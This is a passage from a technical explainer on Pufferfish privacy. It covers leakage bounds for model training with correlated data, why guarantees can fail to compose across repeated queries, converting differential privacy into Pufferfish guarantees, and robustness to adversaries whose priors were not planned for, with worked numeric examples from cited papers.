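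They also offer a method that needs no allowance, because it weights each move by its probability. In the flu example, 15% of the probability stays where it is, 60% moves by one case and 25% moves by two. With α = 2 and σ = 4, a move of d cases has a weight of e^(d²/16), and R is the logarithm of the average weight:

R = ln(0.15 + 0.6e^(1/16) + 0.25e^(4/16)) ≈ 0.10

This is less than half of the 0.25 that the longest move gives for the same noise. Pierquin and colleagues prove that this method never needs more noise than the one based on W.

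The tests on real data measured the noise needed for published statistics, not for training. For student scores, the distance W was 8, compared with a sensitivity of 20 under differential privacy. For census data, both were 1, so using W did not reduce the noise. A version of the weighted method with a different kind of noise reduced the distance to 2.76 for student scores and 0.42 for census data.

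### Releasing only the final model

If outsiders can see the parameters after every step, only the noise added at a given step hides what that step reveals. If they see only the final model, the noise from later steps also helps hide it. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by iteration.

Suppose the secret affects one record, which the training uses once, and the record can shift the parameters by a distance s. When outsiders see every step, R is αs²/(2σ²). When they see only the final model, the noise from that step and each later one can cover part of the shift. If k steps each cover s/k, the total is

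k × α(s/k)² / (2σ²) = αs² / (2kσ²)

With 100 steps, the leakage falls to a hundredth. A record used in the last step gets no such benefit.

This works only if later steps don't enlarge the shift, so two runs that start a step with different parameters and use the same record must not end it further apart. To guarantee that, the model's error must be a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). The error must also curve smoothly, and the more sharply it curves, the smaller the step size must be.

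Correlated records create a further difficulty, because the secret can affect the records used at other steps as well. Pierquin and colleagues extend the theorem to cover this by analysing the whole run at once, so they don't need separate guarantees to add up. For training that uses one record per step, they prove that

R ≤ αη² / (2σ²) × Σ min(2L, cW_t)², summed over all steps t

Here η is the step size, L is the maximum length of a gradient, and c limits how fast the gradient changes as the record changes. W_t is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the record at step t under the two secrets. If the outsider's prior is a bell curve and no term reaches the 2L cap, a record with correlation r to the secret one contributes r² times as much leakage. For 1,000 records, the bound grows as follows:

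| Correlation of each other record with the secret one | Bound, relative to independent records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 251 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1,000 |

When all the records are copies, the result is no better than hiding them as a group. If the secret's influence fades during training, spreading the shift over later steps can lower the bound further. In some cases, leakage approaches zero as training continues.

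These results are theorems, and Pierquin and colleagues did not test them by training a model. Linear regression can meet the theorems' conditions, but a typical neural network can't, because its error is not convex. The theorems also require the data holder to keep intermediate versions of the model private.

### Average leakage as mutual information

Nuradha and Goldfeld take the averaging further in *Pufferfish Privacy*. They measure leakage by mutual information, which is how much an output reduces uncertainty about the secret on average:

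I = E[ln(P(ω | s, w) / P(ω | w))]

The average is over the secret s, the output ω and any public information w. If the output reveals nothing about the secret, I is zero. If it fully reveals a yes-or-no secret to which an outsider had assigned a 50% probability, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. The guarantee limits I for every prior in Θ.

In their example, a company publishes the average salary in a department and wants to hide whether more than a certain number of employees got a raise. Last year's average is already public. Noise based on sensitivity fails if salaries have no cap, but when privacy is measured by mutual information, the data holder can base the noise on the variance instead. By a standard formula, Gaussian noise of variance σ² limits the mutual information I to ½ ln(1 + V/σ²), where V is the variance of the exact answer given the public information. If outsiders can already predict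 this year's average with a standard deviation of $1,000, noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 keeps I below 0.02, however much one person could earn.

Guarantees of this kind also add up in more situations than ordinary Pufferfish guarantees do. But the average leak can be small even when some outputs reveal a lot. Suppose a hospital publishes Bob's diagnosis with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. For an outsider who initially considers two diagnoses equally likely, I is only 0.007, although 1 time in 100 the outsider learns the diagnosis for certain. Ordinary Pufferfish privacy rules this out for every finite ε.

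A very small limit on I provides some protection against the worst case. In the version for differential privacy, a limit of I implies the usual inequality with an allowance of δ = √(2I), so a δ of 0.001 requires I to be at most 0.0000005. Nuradha and Goldfeld prove a similar relationship for Pufferfish under extra assumptions. They apply their theorems to problems such as estimating averages and checking mechanisms for violations, not to training runs. The noise they need grows with the number of values released, so they also propose compressing the data to fewer dimensions before adding noise.

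### Leakage along chosen directions

*Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) handles large releases by projecting the whole output onto a line, which reduces it to a single number, and repeating this for many lines. In one dimension, finding the Wasserstein distance takes little more than sorting the samples, whereas the computing time of the standard method for many dimensions grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of samples.

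The average version of the guarantee limits the mean Rényi divergence over the chosen directions. The joint version gives extra weight to directions that leak more, so it requires more noise. In tests on census statistics with race as the secret, the joint version distorted the statistics more but made attacks less accurate.

Both versions can understate the leakage, because an outsider sees the whole output and not just one projection. Suppose a secret shifts nine statistics by fixed amounts. Projecting onto a random direction keeps, on average, a ninth of the squared shift, so with Gaussian noise the full divergence can be nine times the average used in the guarantee. If a secret shifted all the parameters of a model in this way, this factor could be as large as the number of parameters. Zhang and Vorobeychik prove that the sliced measures never exceed the full divergence, but warn that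 a limit on the sliced measures doesn't imply the same limit on the full one.

For training, they don't calculate distances at all. The data holder matches possible datasets under one secret with possible datasets under the other, and finds the largest number of records, K, that can differ within a batch. The clipped average then moves by at most 2KC/B. This limit holds whatever happened in earlier steps, so the data holder can add up the leakage over the run. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the average gradient, each step adds at most

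α(2KC/B)² / (2σ²)

For differential privacy, K is 1. If Alice's illness could change every record in the batch, K would equal B, and using information about how the records are related would bring no benefit. The method is most useful when a secret affects only a few records.

### A test on 50,000 images

Zhang and Vorobeychik tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The model was a ResNet-22, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters. The secret was the share of training pictures labelled "cat", which they give as either 10.000% or 10.004%. These shares differ by two pictures, but their noise calculation uses a difference of 20.

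The experiment compared two ways of setting the noise. The worst-case version assumes that all 20 changed pictures could appear in every batch. A random batch of 512 contains only 0.2 of them on average, so the other version uses the mean of K² over random batches. It needs much less noise, but its guarantee holds only on average, and an unlucky choice of batches could leak more.

The models were trained with R between 0.5 and 80, at order 16. At the largest values of R, accuracy on the test pictures was about 60% to 70% for the averaged version and 20% to 35% for the worst-case version. Random guessing would score 10%. Both versions had low accuracy at small values of R.

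The accurate models therefore have very weak guarantees. At R = 80, even with the best choice of order, a run that leaked the average amount could change an outsider's odds by a factor of up to about 580 million, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding that. At R = 0.5, the factor would be about 3.4.

These factors are upper limits, and the experiments don't show how much the models actually leaked about the secret. Zhang and Vorobeychik ran a membership inference attack on some models that they had deliberately overfitted to 1,000 pictures, and found that more noise made the attack less successful. They did not test whether an attacker could work out the share of cats.

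## Answering more than one query about the same data

Data holders usually answer more than one query about the same data. A school may publish its flu count every week, and training a model takes thousands of steps. With differential privacy, the leakages at most add up. If two mechanisms satisfy it with ε₁ and ε₂, publishing both outputs satisfies it with ε₁ + ε₂, so the Laplace query system described earlier could divide a total ε across its questions. Pufferfish privacy has no such rule in general, and two outputs that each leak nothing can together reveal the whole database.

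*Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes a version of the Surry Hills subtraction in which an employer asks a health insurer how many of its staff have claimed for a certain condition. The answer is 416 before a new employee joins and 417 afterwards. On its own, 417 reveals almost nothing about the new employee, because the employer doesn't know how many of the others have the condition. A guarantee based on that uncertainty might let the insurer publish the exact number, even though the earlier answer has already removed the uncertainty.

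### Three coin flips

Bai and colleagues construct a more extreme case. A database holds three bits, one for each person, and the only prior treats them as independent fair coin flips. The secrets are the values of the individual bits. Each time the mechanism runs, it chooses at random between two types of output:

- a comparison, which shows whether the second bit differs from the first and whether the third differs from the first (1 if it differs, 0 if not)
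- the parity, which is 0 if the number of 1s in the database is even and 1 if it is odd

Suppose the bits are (1, 0, 1). The comparison is (1, 0). Only two databases produce it, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and they are equally likely, so an outsider still gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1. The parity is 0, which leaves four databases, (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Each bit is 1 in two of the four, so the chance is again 50%. Whichever output appears, the odds ratio for every secret is 1, and the mechanism satisfies Pufferfish privacy with ε = 0.

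Someone who sees both outputs knows all three bits, because 0, 1, 0 has an odd number of 1s, which leaves only 1, 0, 1. Two runs produce both types of output half the time, and getting both takes three runs on average. A version of the mechanism for larger databases also takes three runs on average, however many people they cover.

After the comparison returns (1, 0), the outsider considers only two databases possible, and in those any one bit determines the other two. The prior set contains no such belief, so the Pufferfish condition did not require the parity to be safe against it. Differential privacy would have ruled out releasing the parity, since changing one person's bit always changes it.

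Two mechanisms that each look safe alone can together reveal a whole database, even if one of them is differentially private. In an example from Steinke and Ullman, a mechanism accepts a guess at the entire database and publishes the real one if the guess is good enough. If the database is 10,000 fair coin flips and the guess must match more than 52.5% of them, someone with no other information has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of success, so the mechanism looks almost harmless. But suppose the data holder has also published a noisy copy in which each bit is correct with probability 55%, which satisfies differential privacy with ε of about 0.2. Submitting that copy as the guess makes the mechanism publish the real database almost every time.

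### Adding more secrets or more priors

Bai and colleagues tried to fix the problem within the Pufferfish framework. They began with a single discriminative pair and a mechanism that publishes the real database beside a decoy. The mechanism draws the decoy from the databases in which the other secret is true, and orders the two databases only by which secret each satisfies. One output reveals nothing about which secret is true. But a second run usually draws a new decoy, so an observer can identify the real database as the one that appears in both outputs.

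Protecting more secrets would be safe in general only if the data holder listed every relationship that could reveal a secret when combined with a later answer. The three-bit example already protects every bit, but it fails because the comparison leaks a relationship between bits. The data holder could rule out that comparison by adding the pair "the first two bits are equal" and "the first two bits differ".

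Requiring privacy for a band of similar priors doesn't make repeated runs safe either. Suppose outsiders' priors give a patient with cancer a 35% to 65% chance of being a woman, and a patient without cancer a 40% to 60% chance. A mechanism publishes two statements about one patient, such as "if this patient has cancer, the patient is a woman" and "if this patient does not have cancer, the patient is a man". It takes the sex in the statement that applies from the patient's record and chooses the sex in the other by flipping a coin. For every prior in the band, one output changes the odds of cancer by a factor of at most 0.6/0.35, or 1.71, so the mechanism satisfies Pufferfish privacy with ε = 0.54. Each time it runs again, the coin-flipped statement has a 50% chance of changing, while the other stays the same. An outsider learns whether the patient has cancer as soon as one statement changes,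 which again takes three runs on average.

Including more extreme priors would expose the flaw. An outsider who already knows that the patient is a woman can tell from the output quoted above that she has cancer. But Bai and colleagues explain that this approach works only if the prior set includes near-certain beliefs, in either direction, about every such group of databases. Many of those beliefs would be unrealistic, and protecting against them all would make the released data useless.

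### What must hold for leakage to add up

These mechanisms are contrived, but with ordinary noisy counts too, the privacy loss from several answers can exceed the sum of their separate losses. Song and Chaudhuri prove this with a chain of two records. Suppose Bob can catch flu only from Alice, and has a 50% chance of catching it if she is ill. A clinic publishes the number of ill people with Lap(1) noise. A published value of 2 or more is (e² + e)/2, or 5.05, times as likely if Alice is ill as if she is not, so one answer satisfies Pufferfish privacy with ε = 1.62. Two answers with fresh noise require ε = 3.43, slightly more than twice as much. Ten require 19.3, and the average per answer approaches 2 as the number of answers grows.

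With enough answers, an outsider can tell that the true count is 2, so Bob's 50% chance of escaping infection no longer matters. The outsider is then comparing a database in which both people are ill with one in which both are well. The counts differ by two, so each answer can contribute a factor of up to e².

Bai and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general condition. Take a collection of mechanisms that each satisfy ε-Pufferfish privacy, and suppose their leakage never exceeds the sum, however often the data holder runs them. Then for every pair (s₁, s₂) and every database D in which s₁ is true, there must be weights βₗ on the databases Dₗ in which s₂ is true. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and every mechanism and output ω must satisfy

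ln P(M(D) = ω) ≤ ε + Σ βₗ × ln P(M(Dₗ) = ω)

In other words, D can make an output at most e^ε times as likely as a weighted geometric mean of its probabilities under the other databases. The same weights have to work for every output. The proof assumes finitely many databases and outputs, and has four main steps:

1. Suppose the data holder runs the mechanisms r times, and output ωᵢ makes up a share αᵢ of the results. If leakage adds up, these results are at most e^(rε) times as likely under s₁ as under s₂.
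2. Each likelihood is an average over databases. As r grows, the database that best fits the results dominates the average, and the prior matters only through the databases it rules out. The best fit under s₁ can therefore beat the best fit under s₂ by at most ε per run, on a log scale.
3. For a given D, finding the mix of results that most favours D over every database with s₂ is a linear program, meaning an optimization problem in which everything is linear.
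4. Such a problem has a "dual" with the same solution value. Here the dual searches for the weights βₗ, and a value of at most ε means that one set of weights works for every output.

The three-bit mechanism fails this test for every finite ε. Let D be 1, 0, 1, and consider the databases whose first bit is 0. Of these, only 0, 1, 0 can produce the comparison (1, 0), so it must receive all the weight. But 0, 1, 0 cannot produce a parity of 0, which D produces half the time.

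### Whether the condition amounts to differential privacy

If all the weight is on one database D′, the condition becomes P(M(D) = ω) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = ω). This has the same form as differential privacy, except that D and D′ may differ in more than one record. Bai and colleagues argue that only conditions of this form are acceptable, because they want conditions to satisfy transformation invariance, the earlier axiom about further processing.

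Processing can merge outputs, for instance by rounding 3.9 and 4.1 to the same number. A comparison with a single database still holds after merging, and so do the Pufferfish inequalities. Bai and colleagues state a theorem that conditions with weight on two or more databases are not preserved, provided no condition on the list follows from the others. They conclude that mechanisms should satisfy differential privacy if their Pufferfish guarantees are to add up across queries.

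That theorem appears to be wrong. Suppose two comparison databases have equal weight and e^ε is 1.2. One output has probability 0.1 under the first and 0.4 under the second, so the geometric mean is 0.2 and D may produce it with probability up to 0.24. A second output has the two probabilities reversed and the same limit. If processing merges these outputs, the merged output has probability 0.5 under both comparison databases, so its limit is 0.6, above the 0.48 that D can reach. Hölder's inequality guarantees that D stays within the limit for any weights and any processing. The paper's proof applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to terms with a minus sign, which reverses its direction.

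The weighted condition still holds and rules out the collapses described above. But it allows mechanisms whose privacy losses add up across queries even though they don't satisfy comparisons between single databases at the same ε. Bai and colleagues also cite *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025), in which Blanc, Pires and Pitassi reach a related conclusion. Under their axioms, a differentially private mechanism can replace any acceptable one with almost no loss of accuracy, but this result applies only to independent records.

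### From differential privacy to Pufferfish

Differential privacy is enough to get Pufferfish guarantees that add up across queries, whether or not it is necessary. Bai and colleagues show how to convert a differentially private mechanism into one with such a guarantee, even when records are correlated. The conversion uses what they call the a(b)-influence curve.

The curve describes how quickly a secret's influence fades. Set aside the b entries in the data that are most closely tied to the secret, such as the flu records of Alice and her household. Then a(b) limits how much all the remaining entries together could reveal about her. In symbols,

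a(b) = max over pairs (s₁, s₂) of min over H of max | ln [ P(X_L = x | s₁, θ) / P(X_L = x | s₂, θ) ] |

Here H is a set of at most b entries, and X_L is all the entries outside H. The last maximum is over the values x of those entries and the priors θ. Any upper bound on the true curve is also valid, though it may require more noise.

Suppose changing one entry changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP). Then the mechanism satisfies Pufferfish privacy with

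ε_puffer = b × ε_DP + a(b)

for any b, so the data holder can use whichever b gives the smallest result. The term b × ε_DP covers the entries that were set aside, and a(b) covers everything else. The Markov quilt mechanism is the special case with Laplace noise and records linked in a known network. The new rule works with any differentially private mechanism and any prior.

The following example uses invented numbers for a school of 200 pupils. The target is ε_puffer = 1, and the last column gives the noise for one flu count.

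| Entries set aside | b | a(b) | Largest ε_DP allowed | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 3 | none | – |
| Her household | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | Lap(8) |
| Her household and friends | 20 | 0.1 | 0.045 | Lap(22) |
| The whole school | 200 | 0 | 0.005 | Lap(200) |

Setting aside only Alice doesn't work, because the other records could reveal more than the target allows. Setting aside her household gives the least noise.

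### Paying the penalty once

If the school publishes three counts with Lap(8) noise, it can add up their differential privacy parameters to get 3 × 0.125 = 0.375, then convert the total to a Pufferfish guarantee of 4 × 0.375 + 0.5 = 2. Adding three separate Pufferfish guarantees of 1 would give 3. The penalty a(b) covers what the other pupils' records could reveal even if an outsider saw them exactly, so further answers about the same records don't increase it.

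In general, if the data holder converts each answer using its own point on the curve, with penalty aᵢ, the total is at most

Σ εᵢ − Σ aᵢ + max aᵢ

This matters even more when the total is fixed. To publish three counts within ε_puffer = 1, the school can divide 0.125 by three and add Lap(24) noise to each. If it instead gave each count its own Pufferfish guarantee of 1/3, the household's penalty of 0.5 would exceed that limit. The school would then have to set aside Alice's friends as well, which would raise the noise to Lap(86).

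### Earlier results for time series

Song and colleagues showed that when the quilt mechanism answers K queries about records in a Markov chain, the total privacy loss is at most K times the largest ε among the answers, provided every answer uses the same separating readings. Song and Chaudhuri removed that requirement and lowered the bound to the sum of the individual ε values.

They also proved that the combined privacy loss of any two Pufferfish mechanisms on a chain is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + 2E, where E measures how strongly the two outputs depend on each other once the secret is known. E is zero for independent outputs and would be infinite in the three-bit example.

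Two researchers may publish results from separate stretches of one person's activity data. If the readings were independent, the combined guarantee would be the larger of the two individual guarantees. In a chain, the end of one stretch reveals something about the start of the next, so Song and Chaudhuri add the max-influence between those two readings to the larger guarantee. The total never exceeds the sum of the two guarantees. For example, if each reading matches the one before with probability 0.9 and both guarantees are 1, the total is at most 2 when the stretches are adjacent and at most 1.22 when the second begins ten readings after the first ends. With the approximate version of the quilt mechanism, the total falls to the larger of the two guarantees once the gap is at least as long as either stretch, under some further conditions.

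### A test on check-ins

Bai and colleagues tested their approach on records from Foursquare, an app that people use to log the places they visit. They sorted the places into 78 types, such as bars or hotels, and aimed to name the three most visited types in each of 77 countries while hiding where any user was at a given time. They treated each user's movements as a Markov chain, fitted the chain to the first 400 days of data, and tested on the following 100. This improves on the work of Song and colleagues, who fitted their chains to the same records they were protecting, but the 400 days of records are also confidential and the noise still depends on them.

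Their method uses the exponential mechanism, a standard differential privacy tool that picks an item at random but strongly favours those with high counts. They ran it three times, using a third of the budget each time and removing the chosen type of place after each run. For comparison, they used the Markov quilt mechanism to add Laplace noise to every count and took the three highest. The table shows how often each method correctly named the most visited type of place. In the last two columns, the noise allows for errors of up to 20% either way in the prior's probabilities.

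| ε_puffer | Exponential | Markov quilt | Exponential, uncertain prior | Markov quilt, uncertain prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.0% | 36.3% | 42.4% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 46.4% | 81.8% | 38.6% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 60.8% | 92.8% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 83.4% | 97.1% | 81.9% |

At ε = 1, the exponential mechanism correctly identified the third most visited type 72.5% of the time, and the quilt mechanism did so 30.6% of the time. A second test, on a day of activity data from each of 151 people, gave a similar ranking.

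The uncertainty matters most at ε = 0.5 because it adds the same amount to the penalty a(b) whatever the value of ε. If one probability can be 20% too low and another 20% too high, their ratio can be off by a factor of 1.2/0.8, which adds 0.41 to a(b). That uses most of a budget of 0.5 but less than half of a budget of 1.

Bai and colleagues say the gain comes from matching the noise mechanism to the query. The new theory made that choice possible, but the test doesn't show that the theory protects the same query with less noise. The gain is also surprisingly large. Changing one check-in alters two counts by one each, so Laplace noise for the whole table of counts could have a scale of 2/ε_DP. Three rounds of the exponential mechanism are equivalent to adding noise of scale 6/ε_DP and picking the highest count each time. The quilt results therefore suggest that the comparison added far more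 noise than a single table of counts needs.

### Attackers who combine perturbed records

Some systems add noise to each record separately before it reaches a server. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can combine the noisy reports. In a small example, a user has two records, each with two possible values, and the records differ 98% of the time. The software reports each value correctly with probability 0.72. One report changes the odds on its record by a factor of 0.72/0.28, or 2.57, which is a leakage of 0.944 against a budget of 1. If the two reports differ, as the attacker would expect, together they change the odds by a factor of 6.3, which is a leakage of 1.846.

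The total is slightly less than twice 0.944, so the leakages add up here. The mistake would be to treat a budget for one report as covering both. Differential privacy for a group of two records would have given a valid limit, as would the conversion rule with b = 2 and no penalty.

Chen and colleagues also tested the problem on news articles and reviews. They used random noise to disguise names and other identifying words, then trained neural networks to recover the originals from the surrounding disguised text. The budget allowed more leakage between words that were further apart in meaning. The estimated leakage exceeded the limit in 8.5% to 21.8% of sampled cases, depending on the dataset, network and budget. Adjusting the noise in response to the attacks reduced that share in all 27 settings, by about 4 percentage points on average.

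These percentages depend on the networks' probability estimates, which the researchers derived from how close each reconstruction was to the possible words. The audit could show false leakage if a network is overconfident, or miss real leakage if the network is weak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their audit depends on the attacker, and they give no general theorem for repeated releases.

### How much independence Pufferfish keeps

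A data holder who plans to answer many queries will usually do best to add noise through a differentially private mechanism and use Pufferfish to decide how much. In the invented school, ε_DP = 0.125 corresponds to ε_puffer = 1. In a school where flu spreads more easily, the same noise would give a weaker Pufferfish guarantee, even though ε_DP would be the same. An agency can also use the conversion in reverse to calculate what Pufferfish guarantee its past differentially private releases gave.

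Data holders can also keep their choice of secrets. In the earlier salary-band example, the noise limits how much a release can change the odds between any two salaries in neighbouring bands, whatever everyone else earns. Ten such releases therefore leak at most 10ε to outsiders who treat incomes as independent. If salaries have no upper limit, that noise doesn't satisfy ordinary differential privacy for any ε.

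Releases that rely on an outsider's uncertainty instead of noise are much less safe to repeat. The hospital in the earlier example could publish its exact average blood pressure because natural variation hid the share of men, but every further average leaves less of that variation unexplained. A hospital that publishes only once may accept this, but Steinke and Ullman point out that other organizations may publish related data, which the hospital can't control.

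When a mechanism designed only for Pufferfish is used repeatedly, its total leakage can still stay within the sum of the intended ε values. If the data holder in the four-person flu example published the count four times with the Wasserstein mechanism's Lap(2) noise, the total leakage would be 2.49, less than four times the intended ε of 1. But this has to be checked with a separate calculation for each combination of mechanisms and priors. In model training, researchers have avoided the problem by analysing the whole run together. Zhang and Vorobeychik cite the lack of practical composition tools as one reason for developing their method.

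## Facing an adversary whose beliefs were not planned for

A Pufferfish guarantee covers only the outsiders whose beliefs the data holder listed. In the four-person flu count, the data holder listed one prior, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1 for totals of 0 to 4, and added Lap(2) noise to reach ε = 1. Someone with that prior starts with a 50% belief that Alice has flu, and under the guarantee, no published value can raise it above 73.1%.

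Now suppose an outsider thinks the four people always catch flu together, with even odds that all of them are ill or none are. This person believes the true count is either 4 or 0. A published value of 4 or more is e^(4/2), or about 7.4, times as likely if the true count is 4 as if it is 0, so seeing such a value raises the outsider's belief that Alice is ill from 50% to 88.1%.

Another outsider's beliefs nearly match the listed prior, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.15, 0.46, 0.15 and 0.12. The same published value raises this outsider's belief from 50% to 65.4%, compared with 63.7% for someone who holds the listed prior.

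### How far the guarantee weakens

Song and colleagues prove a limit for outsiders like these. It uses the max-divergence between two distributions p and q, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between their probabilities:

D∞(p, q) = max ln [p(x) / q(x)], over all x

To find an outsider's distance Δ from a listed prior, assume that one secret is true and compare the probabilities that the two priors then give to each database. Take the larger of the two max-divergences, p against q and q against p, and repeat this for every secret. Δ is the largest result, measured from whichever listed prior makes it smallest. A mechanism that satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy for the listed priors then satisfies it for the outsider with

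ε + 2Δ

Given a secret, the probability of an output is a weighted average over databases. If no weight changes by more than a factor of e^Δ, neither does the average. The change could raise the output's probability under one secret and lower it under the other, so the ratio of the two probabilities could change by a factor of up to e^(2Δ).

For the flu count, the distributions if Alice is ill are:

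| Number of people ill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed prior | 0 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| Near miss | 0 | 0.075 | 0.46 | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| Everyone or no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she is well, the distributions are mirror images of these. For the near miss, the largest ratio is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2, so Δ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 and the bound rises from 1 to about 1.36. This bound would allow a belief of 79.7%, well above the 65.4% that this outsider can reach.

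Δ is infinite for the outsider who expects everyone or no one to be ill, because this outsider gives a count of 2 zero probability while the listed prior gives it 0.5. If the outsider instead gave the listed prior a 1% chance of being right, Δ would be ln 100 and the bound would be 10.2, which still rules out almost nothing.

The noise itself still limits what an adversary can learn. Four people can change the count by at most 4, so with Lap(2) noise an adversary who starts at 50% cannot get past 88.1%, whatever else they believe. This protection disappears in larger releases. Lap(2) noise was also enough for a total covering a thousand separate groups of four, but an adversary who believed all 4,000 people fell ill together would learn Alice's status almost for certain.

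### Why the comparison takes the secret as given

Two people may disagree about how likely Alice is to have flu but agree on everything that would follow if she had it or didn't. A release then changes their odds by the same factor, because the Pufferfish inequalities compare the probabilities of an output given each secret. Δ is zero for these two people, although their priors would look far apart if compared without fixing the secret.

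Comparing two priors without conditioning on a secret can also make them look too close. In an example from Song and colleagues, one prior assigns three databases probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another assigns them 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. The largest ratio between the priors is 90. If a secret rules out the third database, conditioning on it rescales the other two probabilities in each prior to sum to 1, and the largest ratio rises to about 91.

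The increase is small here, but it can be larger. If each database's probability differs by a factor of at most 1.2, the secret's probability can also differ by a factor of up to 1.2. Dividing a database's probability by the secret's can then give a result that differs by a factor of up to 1.44.

### A misjudged influence curve

A data holder can also describe the prior set by an influence curve, covering every prior under which the records outside a group of b reveal at most a(b) about the secret. Bai and colleagues work out what happens if the data holder uses a curve a₁ and an outsider's beliefs follow a higher curve a₂. If the data holder chose the noise using a group of size b*, the guarantee for that outsider is at most

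ε + a₂(b*) − a₁(b*)

In the invented school of 200, the data holder set aside Alice's household of four, assumed a penalty of 0.5 for everyone else and reached ε = 1 with Lap(8) noise. If the right penalty was 0.9, the actual guarantee is ε = 1.4. The error of 0.4 is added only once because the curve already compares one secret with the other. It also stays the same as more answers are released, so three counts with the same noise would give 2.4 instead of 2.

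### Choosing whom to cover

Kifer and Machanavajjhala use the smallest possible prior set, which has one member, to show that a data holder can sometimes publish an exact count. They call this case single-prior privacy. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and the prior says that each has a condition independently with probability 10%. An exact count of k moves an outsider's estimate for any one patient from 10% to k/1,000. At ε = 1, the change in the odds stays within the limit for counts from 40 to 231. If the true count is well inside that range, their algorithm almost always publishes it and certifies that it is exact. Outside the range, the algorithm adds noise.

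The clinic gains certainty more than accuracy, since ordinary Laplace noise would shift the count by only about 1.4. It also loses protection against anyone with a different prior. Kifer and Machanavajjhala add that a data holder this sure of the distribution might as well publish it instead of the data.

A wider choice is to cover a band of priors around a reference prior. The data holder could apply the theorem of Song and colleagues by aiming for a smaller ε, so that ε + 2Δ stays within the target. In the flu example, covering every prior within a factor of 1.2 of the reference would require raising the noise from Lap(2) to about Lap(3.1). A factor of 1.28 would require Lap(4), which is enough to protect against every possible outsider.

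Listing particular priors can require much less noise than covering a whole band of them. Adding the near miss to the prior set would leave the Wasserstein distance at 2, so Lap(2) would still be enough. But a band covers every prior inside it, including those a list might omit.

Bai and colleagues built the band into the influence curve and tested this on ALARM, an expert-built patient-monitoring model with 37 linked variables. Allowing errors of 20% either way changed the curve only a little. Their example of cancer and sex showed that a band of similar priors doesn't by itself make repeated answers safe.

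Protecting against every adversary who believes the records are independent amounts to requiring differential privacy. The data holder then doesn't have to estimate any probabilities and can add up leakage across queries, but the guarantee doesn't cover adversaries who know that records are related.

### Dropping beliefs that the data contradict

Kifer and Machanavajjhala also propose hedging privacy, which covers many priors but stops protecting against those that fit the data badly. The data holder chooses a reference distribution f* and a small weight α, such as 0.001. For every possible distribution f of a single record, the prior set then contains a mixture that gives a dataset the probability

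(1 − α) × (its probability under f) + α × (its probability under f*)

If f explains the data at least as well as f*, the second term has little effect, so protecting against the mixture protects against someone who believes f. If f explains the data much worse, the second term dominates, the mixture behaves like f*, and the guarantee no longer covers the person who believes f. Kifer and Machanavajjhala consider this acceptable because that person's conclusions are no longer plausible. They also describe the mixture as the belief of a rational attacker who gives f* at least a small chance of being right.

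With f* at 10%, α = 0.001 and ε = 1, a clinic with 10,000 patients could publish the exact count if it fell between about 890 and 1,140. If the true count were 3,000, the reference would be wrong, and the clinic would add noise. A clinic with 1,000 patients would always add noise, because it would have too few patients to show that f* is clearly better than the alternatives. A clinic needs about 1,600 patients before it can publish any exact count.

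Suppose the exact count is 1,000 out of 10,000, and an employer thought the condition affected 1% of people. The employer's odds that any particular patient has the condition rise elevenfold. Under hedging privacy, this counts as correcting a mistake about the population. Ben was left out of the prior set for the warfarin model for the same reason.

Hedging privacy also assumes that outsiders know nothing in particular about the other patients, so it wouldn't stop someone like Bob's office manager. Kifer and Machanavajjhala present their algorithms as a proof of concept.

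### Earlier releases, and who decides

Outsiders also know whatever the data holder has already published. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give the example of a table with k cells in which the sums of neighbouring cells, x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and so on, are already public. Anyone who learned one cell could work out the rest. If the data holder publishes every cell with Lap(1/ε) noise, each noisy cell yields a separate estimate of x₁, and averaging them divides the variance by k. With 100 cells and ε = 1, the standard deviation falls from 1.4 to 0.14. A set of priors can account for this by including only priors that rule out datasets inconsistent with the published sums.

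Kifer and Machanavajjhala leave the choice of priors to someone who knows the data, such as an epidemiologist for a school's flu count. But an epidemiologist who knows how flu spreads may not know what the neighbours believe, and an expert who works for the data holder may prefer a small set of priors because it allows more accurate results. Publishing the set would at least let other people look for omissions.

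### Setting ε from the odds an agency will tolerate

Even with a suitable prior set, the data holder has to choose ε. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, start from the increase in an adversary's odds that an agency would accept. They compare the odds that a person has a sensitive attribute when the person is in the data with the same odds when the person is not. Before the release, the ratio between the two is P₁₀. The agency chooses a function B(P₁₀), the largest factor by which the release may multiply that ratio, and calls on the rule

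ε = ½ ln B(P₁₀)

It calculates this for every possible P₁₀ and uses the smallest result. The factor of ½ is needed because its version of differential privacy covers adding or removing a record, and changing a record's value can then leak up to twice as much. Pufferfish privacy directly limits how much the odds between a pair of secrets can change, so an agency that will tolerate a doubling could use ε = ln 2, or 0.69.

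One example is a study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants, about half of whom have it. A random choice decides whether the last participant has the disease or is healthy, so that knowing the status of the other 1,094 doesn't reveal theirs. About 0.125% of the population has the disease. Learning that someone took part therefore raises the chance that they have it from 0.125% to 50%, and P₁₀ is about 800.

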